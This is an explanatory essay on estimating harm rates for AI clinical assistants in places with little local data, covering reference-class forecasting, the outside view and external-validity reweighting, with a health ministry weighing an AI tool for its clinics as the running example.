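# Forecasting harm from AI systems where there is almost no local data

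## What a forecast of harm needs, and why the numbers are missing

Forecasting harm from an AI system means estimating how often it will injure people or cause them other losses, and how badly, early enough to affect whether and how anyone uses it. Insurers and road engineers base such estimates on long records of past accidents. People often start using AI systems in places with no such record, either because nobody there has used them before or because nobody wrote down what happened. The forecaster then has to reason from observations made elsewhere, and the hard part is judging how much of that evidence applies.

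Suppose a health ministry must decide whether to put an AI clinical assistant into its public clinics. The assistant runs on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and flags possible mistakes in the notes that a nurse or clinical officer types during a visit. Researchers have tested it, but only in another country. Real health systems face similar situations. In January 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the Gates Foundation committed $50 million to strengthening care with AI in 1,000 African primary care clinics by 2028, beginning in Rwanda, according to OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026). Some of the closest evidence comes from Kenya, where Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested one such assistant in 16 clinics of a single network (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*).

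Kenya is the source setting here, where researchers gathered the evidence. The target setting is the place, population and institutions for which the ministry wants a forecast. External validity means that a result from one setting holds in another, and it can be in doubt whichever way the evidence moves, including from poorer countries to richer ones. In the University of Birmingham's press release on the Kenyan study, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, the team cautions that someone still needs to evaluate whether the findings carry over to higher-income settings, where care is already good.

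What the ministry would like to have is a base rate: how often an outcome occurs in some defined group of past cases. So many serious errors per 100,000 consultations, say, in rural clinics that used the assistant last year. With that in hand, the rest is multiplication:

expected harm = exposure × harm rate × severity

Exposure is the number of people, decisions or uses that could give rise to the harm. The harm rate is the number of harmful events divided by exposure. Severity is the average loss per harmful event, measured in deaths, days of illness, money or another unit that matters to the ministry. "Expected" means averaged over the ways the year could go, so a year with 12 expected injuries could end with 8 or 17.

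The factor usually missing from a forecast of harm is the harm rate in the target setting. Suppose the ministry runs 200 clinics, each with 40 consultations a day on 300 days a year, and staff use the assistant in half of them. Exposure is then 1.2 million consultations a year, which the ministry can estimate fairly closely from its own registers. Its doctors know roughly what a missed pneumonia or a wrong dose does to a patient. But if the assistant causes one serious injury per 100,000 uses, the country should expect 12 a year, and if it causes one per 1,000, it should expect 1,200. The ministry has no records that would show which rate is closer to the truth.

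The numerator is also harder to observe than it sounds, because it should include only events that would not have happened without the system. Clinicians make mistakes unaided, and an AI assistant may prevent more of them than it causes. Identifying the events the system caused takes a comparison group as well as a list of things that went wrong.

### Why the harm rate does not travel with the software

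A language model gives dangerous advice some fraction of the time, and that advice hurts a patient only if nobody catches it. The harm rate is roughly the rate of dangerous advice multiplied by the chance that nobody catches it, and that chance depends on the clinic, not the model.

Say the assistant gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 uses. In a clinic where a doctor reviews the notes and a pharmacist checks the prescription, perhaps 1% of those errors reach a patient, for a harm rate of 1 in 100,000. In a clinic with one exhausted clinical officer and no pharmacist, perhaps 20% do, and the rate is 1 in 5,000. The software is identical and the harm rate is twenty times higher. (These figures too are invented. And the first number need not hold still either: a model may err more often on local diseases or in a local language.)

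Vulnerability is a weakness in people or institutions that lets a failure become a harm. In *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) treat risk as a combination of hazard (the source of danger), vulnerability and exposure. They use the example of the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate malaria in the 1950s and 1960s. The hazard was the same everywhere, and so, largely, was the strategy. The campaign succeeded in many regions but failed in others, including Africa, where weak public health systems still had to treat existing cases while the money went to eradication.

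Some of the relevant weaknesses in clinics can at least be measured. Ireri and colleagues cite figures that 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity and that there are 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, compared with a World Health Organization threshold of 4.45. Neither number converts directly into a harm rate. Given these figures, a rate from a well-staffed hospital is probably too low for most of the region's clinics, but we can't estimate from them how much too low.

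National averages can also hide where harm is concentrated. Suppose a million consultations take place in town clinics, with a harm rate of 1 in 100,000, and 200,000 in remote clinics, with a rate of 1 in 10,000. The expected number of injuries is 10 in the town clinics and 20 in the remote ones, so a sixth of the consultations produce two thirds of the harm. A pilot run only in the towns would give the ministry no data on the clinics where most of the harm is expected.

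### Severity depends on the place too

The same financial loss can be far more severe in one country than in another, even though severity seems like the factor that should transfer most easily, since a death is a death anywhere. Ireri and colleagues compare the effects of a $200 billion disaster on Kenya and the United Kingdom. Kenya produces about $130 billion a year and has foreign reserves of $10 billion, so the loss would be roughly 150% of its annual output. The UK produces about $3.6 trillion a year, so the loss would be about 6% of its output, and after spending its reserves the government could borrow the rest.

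They choose $200 billion because the largest AI companies set their own alarm levels in that range. Anthropic and OpenAI define catastrophic or severe harm as thousands of deaths (OpenAI adds grave injuries) or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on advanced AI, use $1 billion, or more than 50 and at least 100 deaths or serious injuries respectively. Ireri and colleagues propose instead thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or a loss equal to 5% of the affected country's GDP. Applied to three economies of very different size, the money thresholds come out like this:

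| Threshold | Kenya | United Kingdom | São Tomé and Príncipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | about 150% of annual output | about 6% | over 240 years of output |
| $1 billion | about 0.8% | about 0.03% | about 120% |
| 5% of GDP | $6.5 billion | $180 billion | $41 million |

The 5% rule gives a figure for the UK close to the companies' own, which is some evidence that the companies chose their number with large economies in mind. In São Tomé and Príncipe, the smallest economy in Africa, damage would have to exceed everything the country produces in a year to reach even the thresholds in the American state laws.

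Any fixed threshold is a choice, though, and Ireri and colleagues concede that the precise level of theirs, 5%, is debatable. They wanted it low enough that a country could probably recover and high enough to exclude ordinary losses, and 3% or 8% might serve equally well. They also exclude slow harm, so they would class a thousand deaths over a decade as a societal impact of AI, not a severe risk. That boundary is sensible for people looking for catastrophes but wrong for a clinical assistant, because its harm would most likely come as single injuries scattered over hundreds of clinics and several years, and the ministry should count them all.

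### Why nobody has the local numbers

Forecasting harm requires people who can test the system, and few can. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026), by 40 scientists and other experts under a General Assembly mandate, finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the skills to evaluate the most capable models. Computing power, evaluation skill and language data are concentrated where companies build AI, so most governments depend on systems they cannot inspect or audit. Research on the effects of AI also comes mainly from high-income, English-language settings. The report cites a count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the main international discussions on governing AI. This figure suggests limited capacity but doesn't measure it, since a country could be absent from those discussions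 and still be able to test systems.

Testing before launch would in any case supply only part of the harm rate. The rest comes from watching the system in use, where different people tend to know the numerator (harms) and the denominator (uses). A clinic may notice an injury, while the developer knows how many times people used the model. The panel notes that AI producers have no common standard for analysing usage while protecting privacy. If a clinic runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download and operate, the developer may not know how often the clinic uses it.

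Recording harm also requires institutions, the point Orembo (2026) stresses most in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*. Orembo, who works on Kenya's AI policy, separates model risks, such as a system's ability to deceive or to help with a cyberattack, from deployment risks, which arise when particular institutions use a system on particular people. Orembo argues that the usual safety instruments (risk tiers, transparency reports and voluntary commitments) depend on working courts, data protection authorities with real powers, reliable electricity, jobs that leave a paper trail, and a press and civil society able to expose failures. These conditions "convert disclosure into consequences". Without them, the same instruments may do nothing or cause new harm.

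Orembo's opinion piece argues for a mechanism and does not estimate how much more harm follows. Courts, regulators and newspapers correct failures and also leave records of them, such as judgments, complaint files and stories. Where these institutions are weak, the true harm rate probably goes up while the recorded rate goes down, so a low recorded rate there is very poor evidence of safety. Orembo adds that civil society groups often encounter these harms long before any formal reporting system does, which makes them a sensible first contact for anyone estimating a rate.

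Trial results can also be out of date by the time they are published, because models change quickly. The Kenyan trial enrolled its last patient on 16 July 2025, and the journal accepted the paper on 2 June 2026. The assistant used GPT-4o (Michigan Public, 2026), which OpenAI withdrew from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, as it had announced (OpenAI, 2026), though developers could still build on it. A ministry signing a contract today would almost certainly get a newer model, which would probably be better. Writing about an earlier study of the same assistant, OpenAI says that model performance is no longer the limiting factor. OpenAI sells the models, so this claim deserves some skepticism. If it is right, however, most of the remaining uncertainty is about the clinic's staff, workflow and referral hospital, and evidence about these is the least likely to carry over to other settings.

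The UN panel calls this problem an evidence dilemma, because governments need evidence to decide, but by the time it exists it may be too late to act on it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work. For the ministry, waiting would harm patients if the assistant works. Agweyu and colleagues note that in low- and middle-income countries, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions occur among people who had already reached the health system, where a working assistant would help. Waiting for a local study would not settle the question either, because the supplier will have replaced the model by the time the study reports. The ministry will have to base its decision on some forecast, even an unwritten one.

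### Three kinds of scarcity

"There is no data" can describe quite different situations, and the remedy for one is close to useless for another.

Sometimes no local harm rate exists because the system has not been deployed yet. This must be common, since Bengio and colleagues put AI adoption below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The forecaster can then only borrow a rate from a source setting, widen the range to allow for the move, and propose a pilot. A pilot provides less information than people hope. If 3,000 consultations pass without a serious injury, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 1 in 1,000 by the usual statistical rule (three divided by the number of trials), even assuming that staff would have noticed every injury. For the imaginary ministry, a pilot of that size with no serious injuries cannot rule out the 1,200 injuries a year.

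In other cases, people already use an AI system but nobody records the harm. This may be more common than official plans suggest, because many nurses can be using chatbots on their phones in a country with no approved clinical assistant. The UN panel cites an estimate that one in four chatbot conversations touches on health. In these cases the ministry should count uses, have clinicians review a random sample of visits, and telephone patients two weeks later, rather than borrow more foreign evidence. A short list of complaints should not reassure it. If staff report one injury in every hundred, 1,200 injuries produce 12 reports, the same number a system a hundred times safer would produce if staff reported every injury.

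Records may also exist in forms that nobody can compare. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps one database of AI incidents and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology keeps another, while European Union law will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to authorities there. One clinic network may count treatment failures within 14 days, another may count only deaths, and a newspaper archive may include only events that made the news. Adding these counts together gives a meaningless number. Record keepers could fix this with fairly little clerical work, by agreeing on what counts as a harmful event and recording the number of uses alongside each count. Until they do, forecasters can use these records to learn how systems fail, but should not estimate rates from them.

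## Which past cases to count: the reference-class problem

A ministry with no harm rate of its own must estimate one from past cases elsewhere. It chooses a group of these cases, called the reference class, and counts how many went wrong. Different choices can change the forecast by a factor of ten or a hundred, and the rules of probability do not determine which choice is right.

The English logician John Venn described the difficulty in 1866. Every event has many properties, so it belongs to many classes at once, and an outcome may have a different frequency in each of them. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, repeat an example from the philosopher Renée Bolinger. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid to get in. Ten of the crowd were boy scouts, and 9 of those paid. Three were Canadians, and 2 of those paid. Alfred is the only Canadian scout,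 and someone wants to know the probability that he sneaked in. It is 99% if we count him as a member of the crowd, 10% as a scout and 33% as a Canadian. (Taken literally, the counts give the answer. Nine scouts and 2 Canadians make 11 payers unless one person belongs to both groups, and only 10 people paid, so Alfred did. With 11 payers the puzzle is back.)

In 1949 the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. This works when one class contains the other, so for a rural clinic, a rate for rural clinics is better than a rate for all clinics. It doesn't help when two classes only partly overlap, as scouts and Canadians do. Reichenbach thought forecasters then shouldn't draw a conclusion until they had data on the overlap. The health ministry is in this position. It may find a rate for the same assistant in another country and a rate for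 other software in its own clinics, but nobody has observed the overlap, which is the assistant in its own clinics.

Some philosophers think Reichenbach gave up too early. Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem*, proposes a formula for the case without data on the overlap. If the outcome has frequency *r*₁ in one class and *r*₂ in the other, the combined estimate is

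*r*₁*r*₂ / (*r*₁*r*₂ + (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂))

In Thorn's example, Robert lives in a south-facing flat on the third floor. If 60% of people in south-facing flats own a car and 40% of people on the third floor do, the formula gives Robert a 50% chance of owning one, which seems fair. But the formula badly underestimates rare harms, which makes it unsuitable for safety assessment. If both classes have a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, it gives 1 in a million, because it starts from an even chance and counts each low rate as new evidence against harm.

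The reference-class problem remains even if we treat a forecast probability as a degree of belief instead of a frequency. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem affects every major account of probability, and Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a similar point about medicine. A doctor may call a patient's 10% risk a personal degree of belief, but still has to decide which facts about the patient should determine it.

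### Few close matches or many poor ones

Roth and Tolbert also describe an insurer estimating the chance that a customer, Alice, will die within a year. No past customer is identical to Alice, so the insurer has to include people who differ from her. It can choose them in many ways, each with its own death rate. A superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) gives a more extreme example in the forum post *Multitudinous outside views*. Someone forecasting how long Kim Jong-Un will live might start with North Korean men of his age, move on to dictators, and end with dictators of small nuclear powers who know what happened to Gaddafi after he gave up his weapons programme, a class that contains only Kim.

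The ministry has to choose between a closer match and more data, as another set of invented figures shows. Four rural clinics in a neighbouring district, the closest possible match, have used the assistant in 2,000 consultations, with one serious injury. The rate is 1 in 2,000, but with a single event the 95% range runs from about 1 in 80,000 to 1 in 360. At 1.2 million uses a year, that would mean anywhere from 15 to 3,300 injuries. Hospitals in ten countries are a looser match, but they have used the assistant 2 million times, with 100 injuries. Their rate is 1 in 20,000, and the 95% range would mean 49 to 73 injuries a year for the ministry.

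The narrow range is misleading because it accounts only for chance, not for hospital staff catching errors that a lone clinical officer would miss. In the earlier example, that difference alone was twentyfold. Widening the class reduces the calculable error from chance, but it usually increases the error from poor matching, which nobody can calculate from the counts.

### The outside view, and why it works for roads

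Planners of large construction projects have the best-developed method for using reference classes. It goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who distinguished two ways of predicting how a project will go. A planner taking the inside view thinks through the project's tasks and likely obstacles, while one taking the outside view looks at how similar projects turned out. In Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), Kahneman recalls working on a team writing a new curriculum. A friend who was a curriculum expert knew that about 40% of comparable projects had failed, and rated this team slightly below average. Kahneman had the right forecast but, he says, "idiotically" did not act on it.

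Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, made the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting, which *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) sets out in three steps:

1. The planner chooses a class of finished, comparable projects.
2. The planner works out the distribution of outcomes in that class, for example how far the final costs exceeded the estimates.
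3. The planner compares the new project with that distribution. In *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), this means asking whether the project is more or less risky than the others in its class.

The UK's transport department and Treasury adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004. Their class for roads contained 172 completed projects. The first forecast was for a proposed tram line in Edinburgh, which planners had estimated would cost £320 million, according to *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013). The forecasters adjusted that figure using the spread of overruns in the class and the risk of overspending that the client would accept. A client who accepts a 50% risk adds the median overrun. A client who accepts only a 20% risk adds the overrun that 80% of past projects stayed within, and each further reduction in risk costs more.

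*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) uses a five-step method that corrects the planner's guess about where the project belongs in the distribution, because that guess is likely to be too optimistic. The planner checks how well such guesses have predicted past results, and the less accurate they were, the further the planner moves the guess toward the class average. Suppose overruns in the class averaged 40%, the planner expects 10%, and past guesses had a correlation of 0.3 with the outcomes. The corrected forecast is 40 − 0.3 × 30, or 31%.

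Reference-class forecasting suits construction unusually well. There are hundreds of finished projects, each with an estimate and a final bill, so the forecaster doesn't have to guess how many cases there were. Planners' habit of underestimating, which the forecaster wants to measure, is also common to many cities and types of project. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) acknowledges that choosing a class gets harder when precedents are scarce, as with unfamiliar technologies. For an AI clinical assistant, there are few finished deployments to count, and the clinics involved may not have recorded injuries at all.

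### Candidate classes for one deployment

Anyone asked for a reference class for the ministry's 200 clinics could reasonably propose several.

| Past cases | What they reflect | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The same assistant in another country's clinics | The software's mistakes and how staff respond to its warnings | Local staffing, diseases and languages |
| Other digital tools in this country's clinics, such as electronic records | Power cuts, broken tablets, whether staff still use a tool a year after the launch | Mistakes typical of language models, such as fluent advice that is wrong |
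| Earlier programmes run by the same ministry, including its failures | Training, supervision, and how fast officials act on a complaint | Everything about the software |
| New medicines after approval | How often serious problems emerge after good trials | Suppliers replace AI models every few months; a medicine stays the same |
| Consultations in the same clinics without the assistant | How often patients already come to harm, and how often a colleague catches a mistake | The effect of the assistant |

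The last row contains the best local data, and some risk modellers start from the equivalent. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and incident reports. After an expert in the field reviews that baseline, it estimates how much risk the models add. The ministry could do the same, and knowing the baseline would at least expose implausible forecasts. If patients now come to serious harm in 1 consultation in 2,000, anyone who expects the assistant to injure 1 in 100 would need strong reasons. But the ministry doesn't know how much risk the assistant would add, and it needs the other rows to estimate that.

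Ireri and colleagues recommend reference class forecasting to African researchers with little money because it requires only desk research and public databases, although they admit that it works poorly with scarce data and novel systems. For severe risks, they suggest looking at earlier technology disruptions, infrastructure failures and health emergencies in the region. These histories are a good guide to how damage spreads but a poor source of rates, because they include only the occasions when something went wrong. A list of blackouts that killed people omits those that killed nobody, so a forecaster can learn from it how bad such events get but not how often they happen.

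People can also choose a class to fit the conclusion they want. The textbook chapter *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021) describes an article that gave Donald Trump a 3% chance of winning the 2016 election. Its author had put him in a class of candidates who were good with the media but could never be president, none of whom had ever won. In the ministry's case, a supplier might propose the class "approved tools with trained staff", while an opponent might propose "health software that failed". Software that matches a new product to past incidents only automates this choice. The chapter recommends using the simplest classes available and adjusting only for obviously important and objective factors, or averaging over many ways of drawing the classes. Writing down the class before looking up its rate would also help.

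### One class, several answers

People who agree on a reference class can still disagree about the number. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects reference classes for the chance that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people in all areas) would cause human extinction. The subject is far from clinics, but the document lists every estimate, so a reader can see how each choice affects the result. The chance of extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one combines and interprets the classes.

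One of the classes is the arrival of a new, much more intelligent species. Its average estimate for a 50-year period is 6.69% with an arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) and 0.524% with a geometric mean, about 13 times lower. The geometric mean is the *n*th root of the product of *n* figures, so very small figures pull it down sharply. For 1% and 0.0001%, the arithmetic mean is about 0.5% and the geometric mean is 0.01%. (Freitas-Groff's detailed section on species gives 8.24% and 0.907% for the same period, about nine times apart. Freitas-Groff warns that the document is rough.) For a class of product defects, the two means are 2.29% and 0.0645%, about 35 times apart.

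A forecaster who thinks each figure might be the true rate, and who wants the expected number of injuries, should use the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean makes more sense for pooling several people's guesses when one wild overestimate shouldn't dominate. Some of the gap in the product class, however, comes from mixing different outcomes. Its highest figure, 58.5%, is the share of car models subject to a recall within 50 years, while its lowest, about 2 in 10 billion, is a derived chance of dying from recalled meat. Either kind of average is hard to interpret when it combines recalls with deaths.

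The species figures also depend on which species count as intelligent. About half of all species of very large animals died out after humans arrived. If humans are the only intelligent species, the rate is 50%. Freitas-Groff also divides this rate by eight to cover all great ape species, which gives 6.25%, and by 450 to cover all primate species, which gives 0.11%, on the grounds that the other species caused no such extinctions.

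The AI industry's own incident rate depends just as much on the denominator. Since 1982, critical incidents have involved 0.034% of all AI companies but 11.1% of the major ones. The second rate is more than 300 times the first, though both come from the same incident reports. For medicines, the rate depends on the definition of harm. Of the new drugs that US regulators approved between 2001 and 2010, 1.35% later left the market over safety, while 32% had some kind of safety event. A supplier could truthfully quote the 1.35% figure to the ministry, and a critic could truthfully quote the 32%.

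Critics call this sort of exchange "reference class tennis", in which each side cites its favourite class and the argument ends up where it began. Freitas-Groff accepts that there are many possible classes but thinks comparing them is still worthwhile, since some are more plausible than others and the comparison at least shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a very high or very low number. For extinction, mid-to-high double-digit probabilities depend almost entirely on the case of humans and large animals. This seems a fair defence of using reference classes, though more to examine a forecast than to produce one.

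### Harms with no usable class

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would reject the extinction exercise. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecast from past cases is only as good as the similarity between the process that produced those cases and the one that will produce the new event. They place events on a spectrum, with coin tosses at the most similar end. Car accidents come next. An insurer's estimate might vary by 20% with the choice of past data, which is good enough to sell insurance. Geopolitical events are much less similar to past cases. Greece leaving the euro would have been the first exit of its kind, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that one could also treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency.

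Narayanan and Kapoor consider human extinction from AI more unusual than any of these cases. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and mass-casualty accidents as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of them bears on the main unknowns, whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. They limit this conclusion to forecasts of extinction risk and the use of those forecasts in public policy. They think forecasts of AI milestones or economic effects can be useful, and they call uniqueness "a matter of degree, not kind".

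An injury in a clinic is more unusual than a car accident but less so than the Greek exit, if we judge by similarity of process, as Narayanan and Kapoor do. A nurse types notes, software suggests something wrong, and the nurse either notices or doesn't. Health workers have been missing mistakes on paper and on screens for decades, so the estimate can draw on past cases. It will still vary by far more than 20%, because the chance of catching an error differs so much between clinics. The policy objection is weaker too. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about governments restricting people's freedom based on a guess, and accept a lower standard of proof when less is at stake, as it is when a ministry decides whether to buy a tool.

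A mass failure in the clinics is closer to the unique end, however. All 200 would use the same model, so a faulty update could give the same bad advice in every clinic on the same morning. A reference class of separate consultations contains no comparable event. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* acknowledges that the outside view may fail to predict extremes beyond all precedent. The ministry should treat a mass failure separately from the everyday rate of harm, and may have to abstain, declining to give a number because the evidence doesn't support even an order of magnitude.

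### Several classes together

In *Multitudinous outside views*, the superforecaster's approach is to consult several reference classes, because each rests on somebody's model of the world and nobody knows in advance whose model is best. Sometimes the classes give similar answers, and the choice between them then matters little. For example, *Base Rates and Reference Classes* estimates the chance, as of November 2021, that Joe Biden would still be president three years later. Of all presidential terms, 84% ran their full length. Excluding presidents who had already left office by that stage of a term raises the figure to 92%, and mortality tables for a 78-year-old man give 85%.

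In the ministry's case, the reference classes would probably give different rates. Suppose the rate of serious injury is 1 in 100,000 uses in the assistant's record abroad, 1 in 20,000 for other digital tools in the country, and 1 in 2,000 for the ministry's own past programmes. At 1.2 million uses, these rates mean 12, 60 and 600 injuries a year. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean is 224 and the geometric mean is 76. The forecast should include the range from 12 to 600, because either mean alone would hide most of what the exercise found. If doctors expect the assistant to prevent 1,000 injuries a year, buying it is justified under all three classes. If they expect it to prevent 100, the decision depends on whether the ministry's past programmes are a fair comparison, and officials should spend their time on that question.

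Equal weights are only a starting point. Commenters on the forum post note that some classes are less applicable than others, and that two classes may be so correlated that counting both is close to counting one twice. Two sets of trial clinics run by the same supplier would be an example. One commenter adds that people choose from the classes that come to mind, so the true uncertainty is wider than the spread among those classes.

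The superforecaster replies that a causal model matters more than the weights, because it lets a forecaster use a different class for each step of the process. The chapter on base rates splits Biden's chance of leaving office early into natural death (10.5%), assassination (3.5%) and everything else (2%), estimates each from its own set of cases, and again arrives at an 84% chance that he doesn't leave early. For the clinics, the forecaster could use the assistant's record abroad for the rate of dangerous advice, local records of prescribing errors for the chance that nobody catches it, and local doctors' estimates for the severity. Each class then has to match in only one respect. But more steps also create more chances for error. Only four US presidents have been assassinated, and a forecaster who multiplies three uncertain numbers may end up further from the truth than one who borrows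 a single uncertain rate.

### One forecast or a million

Roth and Tolbert argue that the reference-class problem shrinks when a forecaster makes many predictions and can check them. Suppose a hospital has two models that predict which patients will be readmitted. Both fit the records equally well, but for one large group of patients, model A gives an average risk of 30% and model B gives 10%. If 11% of the group are later readmitted, model A was wrong about them, and the hospital can correct it for that group.

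The true figure cannot be close to two widely different predictions, so when the models disagree by a lot, at least one is wrong. Each correction also lowers the model's average squared error, the squared gap between predictions and outcomes. That error cannot fall below zero, so the corrections must end, and by then the two models seldom disagree by much. In Roth and Tolbert's example, about 34,000 records are enough to bring two fairly accurate models within 5 percentage points of each other for 95% of patients.

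A margin of 5 percentage points is fine for readmissions but useless for rare injuries, because predictions of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 differ by less than a tenth of a point. Forecasts of rare injuries can still be tested where they disagree if they are more specific. Suppose one forecaster expects 1 injury per 5,000 consultations in remote clinics and another expects 1 per 100,000. In 20,000 consultations there, the first would expect about four injuries. The chance of seeing none is about 2% if the higher rate is right and about 82% if the lower one is, provided that staff notice every injury and can tell which ones the assistant caused.

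But before the launch, the 1.2 million consultations ahead amount to a single case, because they share one model, one ministry and one health system. If a forecaster borrows the wrong rate, the forecast is wrong in the same direction for all of them, and the errors don't average out. Roth and Tolbert's method also needs outcomes from the population in question, which nobody has until the assistant is in use. The shortage of data is clearer when we count deployments instead of consultations. Laplace's rule, a standard formula for events that have never happened, gives a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* opportunities. If one country has used the assistant without a disaster, the formula gives a 1 in 3 chance of a disaster in the next country, and that number comes almost entirely from the formula rather than from data.

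The ministry can start with 20 clinics, some of them remote, and compare the rival forecasts with the results there before extending the tool to the other 180. A funder that puts similar tools into dozens of countries and records its forecast for each could learn which kinds of reference class tend to produce accurate forecasts.

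## When a result from one place holds in another

Whichever reference class the ministry chooses, most of its evidence will come from clinics elsewhere. Under the strict definition in *Assessing External Validity* (Bo and Galiani, 2019), a result is externally valid if the distribution of outcomes under the treatment stays the same when the population changes. The paper also shows that the error from applying a result to a new population depends on how much the two populations differ and how strongly that difference affects outcomes, but not on the size of the original study. A trial with a million patients could therefore measure the assistant's harm rate abroad precisely and leave the ministry just as unsure whether that rate applies at home.

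Few results would meet this standard, so the ministry should seldom copy a rate unchanged. Sometimes it can adjust the rate instead.

### Adjusting for a different mix of clinics

The simplest adjustment is reweighting. The forecaster takes the effect in each subgroup from the source setting, multiplies it by that subgroup's share of the target setting, and adds up the results:

effect in the target = sum over subgroups of (effect in the subgroup × the subgroup's share of the target)

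The invented harm rates from earlier were 1 serious injury per 100,000 uses in well-staffed clinics and 20 per 100,000 in clinics with a single clinical officer. If 90% of uses in the foreign trial were in well-staffed clinics, the trial's overall rate would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20, or 2.9 per 100,000. If only 30% of uses in the ministry's country would be in well-staffed clinics, the forecast there is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 20, or 14.3 per 100,000. At 1.2 million uses a year, that is about 172 injuries, compared with 35 if the ministry had copied the trial's overall rate.

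This works only if each kind of clinic has the same harm rate in both countries. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when a forecaster may assume that. Their first example is a trial in Los Angeles that measures a treatment's effect at every age. New Yorkers are older, so the forecaster reweights by New York's ages:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z), summed over every age group z

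The asterisk marks the target population, and do(x) means that somebody assigned the treatment, as in a trial, instead of watching who chose it.

Then they change the example so that the data from both cities include language skill but not age. Skill varies with age but doesn't affect how people respond to the treatment, and the two cities have different levels of it. If New Yorkers learn languages younger and the ages are the same, the Los Angeles result applies as it stands, and reweighting by skill would introduce an error. If New Yorkers are older, the result needs adjusting. The recorded data look the same in both cases, so only outside knowledge of why the cities differ can show whether to adjust.

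Health data often use one variable to stand in for another. Suppose the trial recorded each clinic's official grade, and every grade 3 clinic in the source country has a pharmacist. In the target country, a grade 3 clinic may be supposed to have a pharmacist but not actually have one. Reweighting the trial results by grade would then give a precise but misleading estimate.

The treatment itself can also change the recorded factor. One such factor is how often staff act on warnings, since there are no warnings until the assistant arrives. The forecaster then has to weight by how common each response is in the target once the system is running, P\*(z | do(x)). A pilot can measure that in weeks, because every warning provides an observation, whereas serious injuries are too rare to count. The ministry could then apply these weights to the foreign injury rates for heeded and ignored warnings.

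### Which differences block the transfer

Pearl and Bareinboim represent this in a diagram. Arrows run from each cause to its effects, and the analyst adds a marker wherever the two populations might differ. Where there is no marker, the analyst assumes that the mechanism is the same in both. The positions of the markers determine whether and how the forecaster can apply a result from one population to the other.

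| Where the settings differ | In the clinics | What the forecaster can do |
|---|---|---|
| Who would choose to use the system | Younger officers take to it more in one country | Ignore the difference when estimating the average effect, if the trial assigned the system at random |
| A trait that both sides recorded before the system arrived | The share of clinics with one officer | Reweight |
| A recorded step between the system and the harm | How often staff act on warnings | Measure the step locally with the system running, then reweight |
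| Something unrecorded that changes how the harm arises | Counterfeit medicines | Estimate the effect from local data |
| Every mechanism | A health system with nothing in common with the source | Start again from local data |

The method requires the analyst to know, at least roughly, where the two places differ. Pearl and Bareinboim list measurement errors, small samples and doubts about the diagram among the problems it leaves open. The method also allows for any factor altering the effect, so an analyst willing to assume that certain factors don't interact with the treatment can transfer more results.

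I would still keep the diagram, even though it is demanding. They remark that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", because listing threats looks prudent and stating an assumption invites attack.

 A ministry gains from having the assumptions on paper, where a district pharmacist can read them and point out the one that is false.

### A condition the source never had

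Reweighting fails completely when a condition that matters in the target never occurred in the source. Suppose every clinic in the foreign trial was well staffed, but one-officer clinics will handle 70% of the ministry's uses. The formula requires a harm rate for one-officer clinics, and nobody has observed that rate.

Logic alone still limits what the harm rate in one-officer clinics can be. If the assistant gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 uses, as in the earlier example, the rate lies between zero and 100 per 100,000, where the upper figure assumes that every piece of dangerous advice injures somebody. The overall rate for the ministry is therefore between 0.3 and 70.3 per 100,000, or 4 to 844 injuries a year. Enrolling more patients in the same well-staffed clinics would barely narrow that range.

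It is better to look for a second source that includes one-officer clinics, even if it is a poor match in other ways, than to extend a curve fitted to clinics with five, four and three staff. A forecast from the curve would depend mostly on its shape, which can't be checked at the one-officer end. Pearl and Bareinboim point to later work showing that several studies together can sometimes support a transfer that none of them supports alone. If no second source can be found, the ministry should include some one-officer clinics in its pilot.

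### Support factors

A cause seldom works by itself. A match needs oxygen and a dry surface, and philosophers call such extra conditions support factors. Cartwright (2021), in *Rigour versus the need for evidential diversity*, writes the idea as an equation for each person or clinic *u*:

y(u) = β(u) × x(u) + w(u)

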